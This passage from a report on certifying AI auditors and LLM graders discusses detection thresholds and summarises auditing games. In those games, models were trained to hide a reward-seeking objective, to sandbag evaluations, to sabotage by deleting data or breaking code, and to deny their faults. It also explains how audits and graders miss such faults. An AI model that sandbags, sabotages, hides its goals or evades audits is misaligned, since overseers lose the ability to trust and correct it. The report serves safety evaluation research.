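Bayes' rule shows how much a verdict should change someone's estimate that a model is faulty. If *f* is the false-positive rate, the probability of a serious fault after a clean verdict is

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If 100 of 1,000 models are faulty, an auditor with a false-positive rate of 5% clears 855 of the 900 sound ones. If its sensitivity is 35%, it also clears 65 faulty ones, so about 7% of the models it clears are faulty, compared with 10% of the models before the audit. The audit takes weeks and reduces the uncertainty only slightly, but a headline that a model "passed an independent audit" may give the public far more confidence than that reduction justifies.

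If the auditor's sensitivity is 90%, it clears only ten faulty models, and a clean verdict lowers the probability of a fault to about 1.2%. This is slightly above the 1% limit used to derive the pass mark because it is a share of the models the auditor cleared, whereas the limit is a share of all 1,000.

The same calculation gives the share of adverse verdicts that are correct. The auditor with 90% sensitivity flags 90 faulty models and 45 sound ones, so two-thirds of its adverse verdicts are correct. The weaker auditor flags 35 faulty models and 45 sound ones, so most of its adverse verdicts are wrong. Lower sensitivity makes both kinds of verdict less informative, even when the false-positive rate stays the same.

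A clean verdict also gives less assurance when faults are more common. If 30% of models were faulty, a model that received a clean verdict from the better auditor would still have about a 4.3% chance of being faulty. To judge how far to trust a verdict, a reader therefore needs both the auditor's test results and some estimate of how many models are faulty.

### Choosing the acceptable risk

The share of faulty models is partly a matter of fact, and a regulator could in principle estimate it from the auditor's results. In the example above, the auditor with 90% sensitivity would flag 13.5% of the models, and a regulator who knew both of its error rates could calculate that 10% are faulty. This would work only if the auditor were as good at finding natural faults as planted ones.

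But *p* also depends on what counts as a serious fault. The share could be close to 100% if a regulator counts every safeguard that a determined expert can defeat, but may be far lower if it counts only faults that could contribute to mass deaths. The regulator must also decide whether to use one figure for the whole industry or give careful developers credit for making fewer faulty models.

The tolerated risk, *r*, is a policy choice. Evidence about the likely harm can inform it, but someone must weigh that harm against the costs of delay and the benefits of the model. A regulator might accept a 1% chance of clearing a model that leaks personal data and only a 0.1% chance for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. Small changes in either input have a large effect on the test:

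| Share of models with a serious fault (*p*) | Tolerated chance of clearing a faulty model (*r*) | Minimum sensitivity | Planted faults needed, with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 80% | 14 |
| 10% | 2% | 80% | 14 |
| 10% | 1% | 90% | 29 |
| 20% | 1% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% | 299 |

Nobody is likely to build 299 convincing faulty models for one test, so a regulator that wanted the lowest risk would have to rely on more than an individual auditor. Two auditors with 90% sensitivity each could together reach 99%, but only if their mistakes were independent, which is unlikely if they have similar training. The regulator could also require stronger safeguards so that fewer faulty models reached the auditors.

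The formula also assumes that nobody releases a model with a fault the auditor has found. If developers fix or withhold only half of the faulty models that auditors identify, the chance that a model is both faulty and released rises from 1% to 5.5%, with *p* at 10% and a sensitivity of 90%. Raising the pass mark would help little, because even with a perfect auditor the chance would be 5%.

### Where planted faults can mislead

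The most basic doubt about these tests is whether auditors who find planted faults would also find natural ones. A planted fault may be easier to find because someone designed it to be clear enough to score, or harder if the examiner trained the model to hide it. *AuditBench* found that success varied greatly with how the models had been trained. Auditing was easier when researchers had used synthetic documents than when they had used demonstrations of the behaviour, and it was harder still when the models were better trained not to confess. An examiner could therefore raise or lower auditors' scores just by training the models differently.

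Aircraft engineers have the same problem. According to AFGROW, notches made with an electrical discharge are poor substitutes for surface fatigue cracks in eddy-current inspection, which detects flaws through their effect on electric currents in the metal, but they may be the only option for ultrasonic inspection below the surface. Koshti and colleagues describe a "transfer function" that relates the signals from one type of flaw to those from another, such as artificial and natural flaws.

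An AI examiner could try something similar by planting faults in several ways and adding some natural ones, such as faults in earlier model versions that developers later had to fix. Suppose auditors found 90% of the planted faults but only 60% of the natural ones. With *p* at 10%, the chance of clearing a faulty model would be 4% instead of 1%, and the regulator would need a stricter test. The results would still somewhat overstate the auditors' ability, because the known natural faults are the ones somebody managed to find.

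The 29-fault calculation also assumes that each fault is an independent trial. AFGROW states that inspecting the same crack several times doesn't count as inspecting several cracks. AI faults can be nearly identical even in different models. Suppose an examiner plants 30 faults, ten minor variations on each of three types, and an auditor that recognises a type finds all ten versions. A perfect score of 30 may then be little better evidence than three out of three, which supports only the conclusion that the auditor's sensitivity is above about 37%. The examiner should use many different types, vary the models and the ways of planting the faults, and count closely related faults as a group.

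Test items can also leak. *AuditBench* released its models so that others could study auditing methods, but candidates could practise on them, which makes them unsuitable for an official exam. Even secret items become known as auditors take the test and change jobs. CLIA forbids laboratories to discuss test samples with each other before the deadline for reporting results, and a laboratory that intentionally sends its samples elsewhere for analysis may lose its certificate for at least a year. Enforcement can lead to disputes. In a 1999 case described by the Department of Health and Human Services, CMS concluded that a laboratory had sent test samples to another laboratory or improperly worked on them with it, which the laboratory denied.

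AI examiners would need similar rules and a steady supply of new faults. They could retire each item after a few uses and compare scores on old and new items of similar difficulty. If auditors score much higher on the old items, those items have probably leaked.

People also try harder when they know they are taking a test. CLIA requires laboratories to mix the samples into their normal work, have their usual testing staff handle them, and test each one no more times than they would a patient's sample. The person who tests the samples and the laboratory's director must both attest to this. But G2 Intelligence, a trade publisher, noted in a report with 2013 figures that no outside supervisor watches the work, so the system relies largely on honesty.

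An unannounced test would be more realistic. With a developer's agreement, an examiner could occasionally replace the model in a real audit with a version containing a planted fault, then tell the auditor afterwards. The auditor would have to repeat the audit on the real model, and safeguards would be needed to ensure that the developer could not release the faulty version by mistake. Examiners could also stop firms from sending only their best people. To measure a whole facility, AFGROW recommends choosing inspectors at random, in proportion to how many inspections each one does.

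An average score can hide a failure on the most serious type of fault. Suppose an examiner plants 40 faults, of which 36 let users obtain mildly offensive text and four let them obtain instructions for a biological weapon. An auditor that finds all 36 offensive-text faults but none of the weapon faults scores 90%. CLIA avoids this problem by requiring a perfect score on blood groups and heavily penalizing anyone who overlooks cancer. AI examiners could score each type of fault separately and fail any auditor that missed one of the worst faults.

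However, separate pass marks make the test much larger. Five types with 29 faults each would need 145 faulty models, and an auditor with 98% sensitivity on every type would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect score on all five. A regulator could reserve the 29-fault standard for the most serious type and require 14 faults without a miss for each of the other four, which would show a sensitivity above 80% and reduce the total to 85 models. It could also approve auditors only for the types they had passed, as CLIA certifies laboratories for particular specialties. A small team that excelled at testing biological safeguards could then do that work without passing the test for cybersecurity.

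## Do auditors find faults that were planted on purpose?

In experiments with planted faults, results have ranged from a team that misjudged four of five models to an auditor who judged all five correctly. None of these experiments shows that an auditor can find 90% of faults, the minimum in the earlier example where a tenth of models were faulty. Success depended on what the auditors could see, whether a person read the evidence, and how the researchers had planted the fault.

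Most of the experiments are blind auditing games. Researchers train a model to have a particular fault, and other people or AI agents investigate it without knowing what the fault is. Some games contain only faulty models, so they cannot show how often auditors would report a fault in a sound one.

### What deeper access adds

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams of researchers searched for a model's hidden objective. Anthropic had trained the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to seek high scores from a reward model, a separate AI system that grades a chatbot's answers during training. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as favouring any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Claude about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude then exploited others too, which suggested that its objective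 was high scores in general. Anthropic also trained it never to reveal this objective.

The teams knew that something was wrong with the model, but not what. After a period of open investigation, the organisers showed them one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify all 52 errors. Three of the four teams succeeded. Those three could search a sample of the model's training data, but the fourth could not.

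The data helped because a very small part of it described the invented errors. Once a team found those documents, it could read the list or ask the model for all the information it could give on the subject. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into concepts people can interpret. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the data by meaning worked just as well. Sparse autoencoders did have an advantage when the model added chocolate to an omelette. Searching the data for similar recipes found only more recipes, while the model's internal activity pointed to reward models.

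Four teams and one model are too few to settle how much the data mattered. If exactly one team was going to fail for an unrelated reason, it had a one in four chance of being the team without the data. Anthropic also warns that real faults may not come with a small set of documents that explains them. Still, an outside evaluator who can only chat with a model is much closer to the position of the team that failed.

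In July 2025, Anthropic researchers set the same problem for an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. Under realistic conditions, a single agent solved it 13% of the time and tended to stick with an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Repeated attempts may explain much of that gain, since even four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time. The researchers had also used this problem while developing the agent, so both figures may be too high.

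They built two other agents for narrower jobs. One takes a description of a behaviour and writes a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it, and most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. This agent is useful to an auditor who already knows what to look for. The other agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything worrying. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to find them among many suspicious conversations. The 70% is therefore the share of behaviours for which there was evidence to find, and a tired or hurried reader might find fewer.

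Britain's AI Security Institute tested access in another way. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do worse on a test than they could. Such a model could score below a capability threshold that it actually exceeds. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Some of the other three had harmless quirks meant to attract suspicion. A second team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

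The auditing team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts (records of the models' answers and actions), try different prompts, and measure the models' internal activity for signs of deception, but it could not train the models. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three sound models, so it judged one of the five correctly. Its report called the sandbagging model it had missed "the only model that should be deployed".

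The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers to the test questions. A single correct answer was enough to make the missed model's scores jump, and the team raised its estimate that this model was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. It also cleared one of the sound models. But it became less confident about the model it had caught earlier. That model sandbagged only on a set of hacking exercises, and the team had no time to train it on one of them. The team finished with two correct judgments out of five, slightly worse than the average from tossing a coin.

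Taylor and colleagues say that with more time, the team would probably have caught the second sandbagging model and cleared another sound one, raising its score to four out of five. However, they reached this conclusion after they knew the answers, when it is much easier to see which test would have worked.

Training on a correct answer removed the sandbagging in every case, but it also improved some models without it, so a jump in scores was not proof of sandbagging. Full performance is enough for an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, but an auditor who has to say whether the model can be trusted needs to know whether it was sandbagging, because a model that deceives its testers in one way may do so in others. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* makes this point and adds that the promising methods require deeper access than outside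 evaluators often get.

The game was deliberately hard because the team that prepared the models was trying to defeat the auditors, as a dishonest developer might, and could choose the tests as well as train the models. In a practice round, the team made only a token effort to mislead the auditors. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly worked on those simpler models, although one sandbagging model went undetected. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might be easier to catch if it reasoned openly about its strategy, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

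Both games suggest that auditors need more than chat access to the model, though the evidence comes from only five teams. The institute's game also shows that access helps little if auditors don't have enough time to use it.

### What a human reader adds

Human auditors did much better in a game where the faulty models had not been trained to evade an audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of the alignment audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two sound versions.

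An automated agent called Petri tested the models in a wide range of invented situations. It started from about 700 instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts, with a summary and scores for each. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident that the three saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company, and less than 50% confident that either of the two sound models was.

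The agent's own report exposed only one of the three, the model that the researchers had trained to do as much damage as possible. In its notes on individual transcripts from the other two, the agent almost always flagged the sabotage, and some of the transcripts even contained explicit statements of intent. But it left this evidence out of its overall summary, and the two models' average scores were similar to those of the sound models.

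The evidence got lost because all five models, including the sound ones, misbehaved erratically more often than Anthropic's released versions of Claude. Averaging can hide sabotage. Suppose an agent scores 2,000 transcripts from 1 to 10 for bad behaviour, and a sound model averages 2.00. A saboteur gets the same scores except in 20 transcripts, where it scores 10 instead of 2. Its average is 2.08, a difference nobody would notice. But anyone who read the highest-scoring transcripts would soon find the sabotage.

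Bowman did roughly that. He found most of the incriminating examples by going through transcripts with high scores, and a score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful. The agent would have succeeded alone if its report had compared the saboteurs with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores were much lower. Averages may therefore be enough to spot one bad model among well-behaved ones, but they work badly when every model is a little erratic, which could easily be true of early versions that developers send out for testing.

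Reading the worst transcripts works only if a model sometimes does something blatant, as all three saboteurs did. If a model instead wrote code that was just slightly worse than it could produce, no single transcript would give it away, because each bug would look like an honest mistake. The auditor would then have to compare the model's average performance with what it should be able to achieve. Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their automated agents do this kind of investigation effectively.

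The AI Security Institute's game had shown that people reading transcripts can badly misjudge models in such cases. Its team relied mainly on transcripts and prompting. Harmless quirks made the sound models look suspicious, while one of the sandbagging models only looked weak. Human review saved Anthropic's audit because the transcripts already contained the proof and reviewers only had to find it.

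A score of five out of five is also limited evidence of accuracy. It is unlikely to be luck, since tossing a coin for each model would produce it about 3% of the time. But finding all three sabotaging models supports only a sensitivity above about 37%, and clearing both sound models is compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 80%. Bowman also knew the company's models and methods far better than most outside auditors would.

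His task was easier because the saboteurs misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. But two of them did something blatantly destructive in fewer than 1% of tests based on ordinary users' coding tasks, and the agent still produced examples for him to find. An evaluator who checked only a few dozen ordinary tasks would probably have seen no such behavior.

### Why a good tool may not make a good auditor

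*AuditBench*, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours, allows a much larger experiment, because an AI agent can audit the same model repeatedly without remembering the answer. Each model has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appear only in certain situations.

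The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most versions of the experiment it had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written a set amount of text, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses right. The researchers tried 13 combinations of tools, with 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs per combination.

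*AuditBench* reports that the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool has a helper model write varied text openings, which the model under investigation continues as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot. This requires control over the raw text that the model receives, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. When the agent had to write the openings itself, the technique was no better than chat.

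The researchers call this problem the tool-to-agent gap. A tool may reveal good evidence when they test it separately but still fail to help the agent that uses it. One reason is that agents underuse their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper, the agent never tried it. An earlier account of *AuditBench* reports that agents often used a helpful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.

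A tool can also distract the agent from work it would otherwise do well. Some agents received summaries of conversations that Petri had held with the model. These agents questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. The summaries raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs when the behaviour was giving in to users who are wrong, but lowered it from 60 to 37 when the behaviour was withholding information from users who might harm animals. Across all the behaviours, agents with the summaries did slightly worse than agents with chat alone.

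One remedy is to run both kinds of audit and pool the findings. If the pooled audit did only as well as the better method on each of these two behaviours, it would succeed in 101 of 128 runs, compared with 77 with chat alone and 78 with the summaries. It would also double the number of guesses to check.

Finally, an agent may see the right evidence and misunderstand it. One model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The summaries described this planted behaviour directly, but agents mistook it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool pointed the agents towards competitive programming, but they asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this cheating.

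People can also fail to use a tool that would help them. In the AI Security Institute's game, a detector based on the models' internal activity would have led to somewhat better answers than the team gave. But the team found its results hard to interpret and did not trust it enough to rely on it. Buying an excellent tool therefore does not show that a firm's auditors can use it.

Deeper access had mixed effects in *AuditBench*. Tools for inspecting the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group, but had little or no effect for other groups and lowered the rate for some. One tool, which altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they did not have. These results concern a fairly weak agent given one extra tool at a time, and the researchers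 expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### How the planting method changes the score

The researchers made four versions of each of the 14 behaviours. They planted the behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used either milder or stronger training to stop the model from confessing.

These choices affected the success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and given the milder training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models trained with demonstrations and given the stronger training. On that harder group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

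The results for the best tool, plain-text continuation, show how much the choice of test models could mislead a regulator. On models trained with documents, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the milder training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. A model that has read thousands of documents about its own fault may well reproduce one when asked to continue a text. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models trained with demonstrations and the stronger training. An examiner who tested only models trained with documents could therefore conclude that the agent nearly met a 90% standard.

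Nobody knows which kind of planted fault most resembles faults that arise naturally, so *AuditBench* recommends validating tools on many differently trained models. It also warns that deliberate, narrow training may leave traces that make all of its models easier to audit than models whose faults developed gradually.

Chat was enough to find behaviours that appeared constantly, but faults that need a particular trigger were harder to find. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. An agent with only chat rarely discovered this because it had no reason to mention Anthropic. Another tool makes the model write messages as if it were the user. In these messages, the model claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. With that tool and a helper model, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one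 version and 14 of 16 on another.

An auditor may also miss a fault because the examiner failed to plant it properly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 *AuditBench* models before using them to test a detection method. Seven passed, which required showing the planted behaviour in more than half of responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. The comparison model was Qwen3-14B, so the check apparently covered the smaller models that *AuditBench* released alongside its main set. *AuditBench* had also found the planted behaviours in those models, but by a looser standard.

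In the study's experimental setup, the detection method worked on all seven models that passed the screening for clear faults. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on the six models whose faults were fainter or absent. Natural faults can also be faint, and nobody screens them for clarity before an audit.

Planting a fault can also create one that nobody intended. While checking their models, the *AuditBench* researchers found that some continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, and they traced it to an error in the training data. An agent that correctly reported this fault would have been scored as failing. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The success rate with chat alone changed little, from about 37% in the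 earlier account to 35.5%.

### Has any auditor shown 90% sensitivity?

The results are hard to compare because the auditors had different tasks. Bowman had to say which models were saboteurs, while the *AuditBench* agent had to name a specific behaviour.

| Experiment | Auditor | Planted faults found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hidden objective | Three teams with training data | All three found the one fault | None in the game |
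| Anthropic, hidden objective | One team without training data | Did not find it | None in the game |
| Taylor and colleagues | Human team, no training of models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Same team, allowed to train models | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Human working with an agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Agent alone | 1 of 3 | Not reported |
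| *AuditBench* | Agent with chat only | 35.5% of runs | None in the experiment |
| *AuditBench* | Agent with the best tool | 58.0% of runs | None in the experiment |

The only perfect scores come from very small games. When three teams all find the same fault, this shows that it could be found with the right data, but not that any of them would find another. In the games that included models without planted faults, the auditors judged a total of ten models, counting the institute's five only once, which is far too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

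*AuditBench* has many more runs, but they cover only 14 behaviours, and repeated audits of the same model are not independent tests. The repeats are little help in predicting how the agent would do on a new behaviour, especially since its success on these 14 ranged from nearly always to nearly never. The strict test would also need 29 distinct faults, about twice as many as *AuditBench* has.

The agent's scores would also be too low even if they held up elsewhere. In the earlier example, at most 1% of all models could be faulty and still be cleared. If the agent cleared every model whose fault it could not name, that share would be 4.2% with the best tool and about 6.5% with chat alone.

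Even those figures overstate the agent's ability, because it had ten guesses at the one behaviour planted in each model. Most of the guesses in a successful run were therefore wrong or described something else, and a developer who received the list would have to investigate all ten. The agent also knew that there was something to find, so it always produced a list. It never had to decide whether a model was sound, and a release depends on that decision.

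More attempts could raise the sensitivity, but they would also add wrong guesses. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. Auditors who pooled all 16 runs would have had 160 guesses and no easy way to tell which one was right. Better tools helped more than repetition here. When a helper model wrote its prompts, the agent found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs.

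A high score on today's planted faults might also not carry over to more capable models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that if models often recognise an audit and can hide their misalignment when they do, nobody should expect audits to catch them. It suggests measuring how well a model can evade detection, including how well it notices a test, and using the result to decide how far to trust a clean verdict. *AuditBench*'s models had learned to deny their faults, but not to stop showing them during an audit. Anthropic's three saboteurs had not learned to do either. An auditor could therefore find every fault of these kinds without having been tested on a model that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

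## What must be shown before an AI system is used as an evaluator?

AI systems did much of the evaluating in the experiments with planted faults. *AuditBench*, for example, used one AI agent as the auditor and another model to judge whether any of its guesses were right. If the second model had often been wrong, the success rates would have been wrong too. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* explains that evaluators use AI this way because human grading is slow and expensive and the number of evaluations keeps growing, but warns that they first need to check how reliable the AI system is for the specific task.

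### Why each job needs its own test

AI evaluators are most commonly used for grading. An AI grader, also called an autograder or LLM judge, assesses a model's answer, for example on whether the answer would help someone commit a crime. To qualify, the grader should give the same verdicts as competent people on answers like those it will grade.

AI systems also write test scenarios, and they can leave gaps. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked GPT-4o mini to adapt risky prompts to different countries and cultures. This worked for questions about subjects such as finance, but the model often refused to adapt prompts about violence and other obvious harms, so the researchers wrote those by hand. The final set had 300 prompts of the first kind and 56 of the second. An evaluator who overlooked the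 refusals would have tested the most obvious harms least. Evaluators could check for such gaps by counting how many known faults a system's scenarios reveal.

Other AI systems search or summarise transcripts that are too long for people to read in full. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns a transcript into an outline with links to the original passages, so a reader can check each claim. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide by researchers at UK AISI, CAISI and METR, says that AI scanners show promise for detecting explicit signs of cheating, but that their performance varies with context. An accurate summary can still leave out what matters most, as the automated report on Anthropic's saboteurs did. A tester could insert known incidents into transcripts and count how many appear in the summary.

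An agent that runs a whole audit needs a test with planted faults, even if each of its parts has qualified separately. If its scenarios trigger 90% of the faults, its scanner detects 90% of those, and its summary includes 90% of what the scanner detected, the audit reports only 73% of the faults.

### Validating a grader

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. It calls this one of the most important procedural changes when evaluators move from human to automated grading. But it does not say how large the sample should be or how well the grader must do.

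A representative sample contains the same mix of topics, languages and types of request as the real evaluation. For example, *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models help with research misconduct, sampled 200 responses for each of five ways of framing a request, 1,000 in total. Three people labelled each response independently. Two AI graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with the majority label about 91% of the time. They agreed with it least often on covert requests, which a less varied sample might have left out.

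Evaluators need several human labels for each item because people disagree. In a check of the AI grader for *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people agreed on 88.9% of 90 items. A grader that matched one person 89% of the time would therefore agree with that person about as often as another person would, but an evaluator with only one set of labels could not know that. The labellers must also be competent. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), hired labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples with known answers. The researchers then reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95% of them.

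The evaluator should set the pass mark before seeing the results. Otherwise it could try a dozen versions of the grader's instructions and report the one that happened to do best. For the same reason, it should not validate the grader on transcripts it used to improve the instructions.

### How a grader can agree 98% of the time and find nothing

Suppose people label 1,000 transcripts and find 20 harmful. A grader that calls every transcript safe would agree with the human labels on 980 of them, or 98%, but miss every harmful case.

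Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The human labels are "safe" 98% of the time and Grader A's are "safe" 100% of the time, so they would agree on "safe" by chance in 0.98 × 1 = 98% of cases. Grader A never uses the label "harmful", so its sensitivity is 0 and chance agreement on that label is also 0. Expected agreement is therefore 98%, the same as observed agreement, and kappa is 0.

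Two other graders show why an evaluator should report both numbers:

| | Harmful transcripts found (of 20) | Safe transcripts wrongly flagged (of 980) | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0 | 0 | 98% | 0 | 0% |
| Grader B | 16 | 16 | 98% | 0.61 | 80% |
| Grader C | 10 | 0 | 99% | 0.66 | 50% |

Grader B agrees with people exactly as often as Grader A but finds most of the harmful transcripts. Grader C has the highest agreement and the highest kappa but misses half of the harmful transcripts. A pass mark based on kappa alone would favour Grader C over Grader B, which is the better choice if missing a harmful transcript is much worse than rereading a safe one.

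*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small AI grader on 54 cases. For most types of case, it agreed with the human labels about as often as a grader that always gave the most common answer. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared graders with human labels on 596 responses. When three general-purpose chat models flagged a response as harmful, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, but they found only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. A classifier built for the task found 97% of them, and 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Someone who chose a grader only by how often its flags were correct could easily have picked one of the chat models.

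Twenty harmful transcripts are also too few for a demanding test. Even if a grader found all 20, we could be 95% confident only that its sensitivity was above about 86%. To show sensitivity above 90%, it would have to find all of 29 harmful transcripts. If 2% of transcripts were harmful, getting 29 would take a random sample of about 1,450.

An evaluator can save work by having people read a larger share of the transcripts the grader flagged than of those it cleared, but it must then correct for the uneven sample, as *MUSE* (2026) points out. Suppose a grader flags 200 of 10,000 transcripts. People read all 200 and find 150 harmful, then read a random 200 of the other 9,800 and find two harmful. Each cleared transcript in the sample stands for 49, so the grader probably missed about 98 harmful ones, and its sensitivity is about 60%. Without the correction, it would seem to have caught 150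 out of 152. Even the corrected estimate is rough, since finding one missed case in the sample instead of two would have raised it to about 75%.

### How much graders disagree

In a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six AI graders whether responses were safe. On requests for advice in regulated fields and for automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, the graders agreed 74% of the time in English. Corrected for chance, their agreement was −0.04 on a scale similar to kappa, slightly worse than chance. On violence and other obvious harms, it was 0.60. One grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that it is unsafe for an AI model to give such advice at all. The graders were partly applying different definitions of safety, so adding more graders would not have settled which definition was right.

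The wording of a grader's instructions can matter as much as the choice of grader. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, with twelve versions of the same instructions. Depending on the version, Claude classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of the same DeepSeek V3 responses as harmful. If a regulator allowed at most 20%, DeepSeek V3 would pass under some versions and fail under others.

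The effect was much smaller for some models and topics. The range was only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1. Among topics, copyright varied most, and people may reasonably disagree about what is harmful there. The range for chemical and biological requests was 4.3 points, which is still considerable given an average rate of only 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which version was most accurate.

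Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote the safety policy that graders had to apply, and three people checked that each rewrite meant the same as the original. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the researchers repeated the same instructions. Between 18% and 43% of all observed changes were unreasonable, meaning that they occurred on clear cases under rewrites with the same meaning. A newer grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than after a repeat, which suggests that better models may largely solve this problem. But 31% of its changes were still unreasonable.

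*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic results. It compared four specialised graders with 6,642 human labels of responses to attempts to get around models' safeguards. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the graders were right only slightly more than half the time. However, people had labelled only responses that another AI grader had already flagged, which removed most of the obviously harmless ones and made the task unusually hard. The graders were also older than those in *SciIntBench*, which agreed with people about 91% of the time. The two results are compatible because a grader can do well on ordinary responses and badly on the strange ones that attacks produce, so an evaluator testing safeguards needs to know how accurately its grader judges responses to attacks.

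### Graders that favour their own answers

A grader may score answers from its own model too highly. Comparing scores alone cannot prove this, because the model's answers may be better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using programming tasks and looking only at code that failed when run. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models.

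GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the 12 graders on these tasks, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its few mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own work, which an overall accuracy score would not have shown. Some other graders showed no clear preference for their own code. On a medical benchmark without such definite answers, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. In another test, a majority vote among five graders reduced the bias but did not remove it.

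Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to reduce an AI grader's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that this removed only about 8% of the bias in a set of medical answers. A grader may favor the style and reasoning that its own training produces. The bias also varies widely between models. *UDA* (2025) found that on one set of questions, some models overrated their own answers by as much as 90% compared with other graders, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%. A general rule about self-preference would therefore be a poor substitute for testing the particular grader.

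Choosing a grader from another company may not be enough either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models made the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. All nine graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them by this measure, even after the study controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

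Shared blind spots also weaken panels of graders. If two graders each find 90% of harmful transcripts but the second misses half of those the first missed, together they find 95%, rather than the 99% they would find if their mistakes were independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which the graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The human labels may be wrong in some of those cases, but agreement among graders is still weak evidence that they are right.

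### When a grader must qualify again

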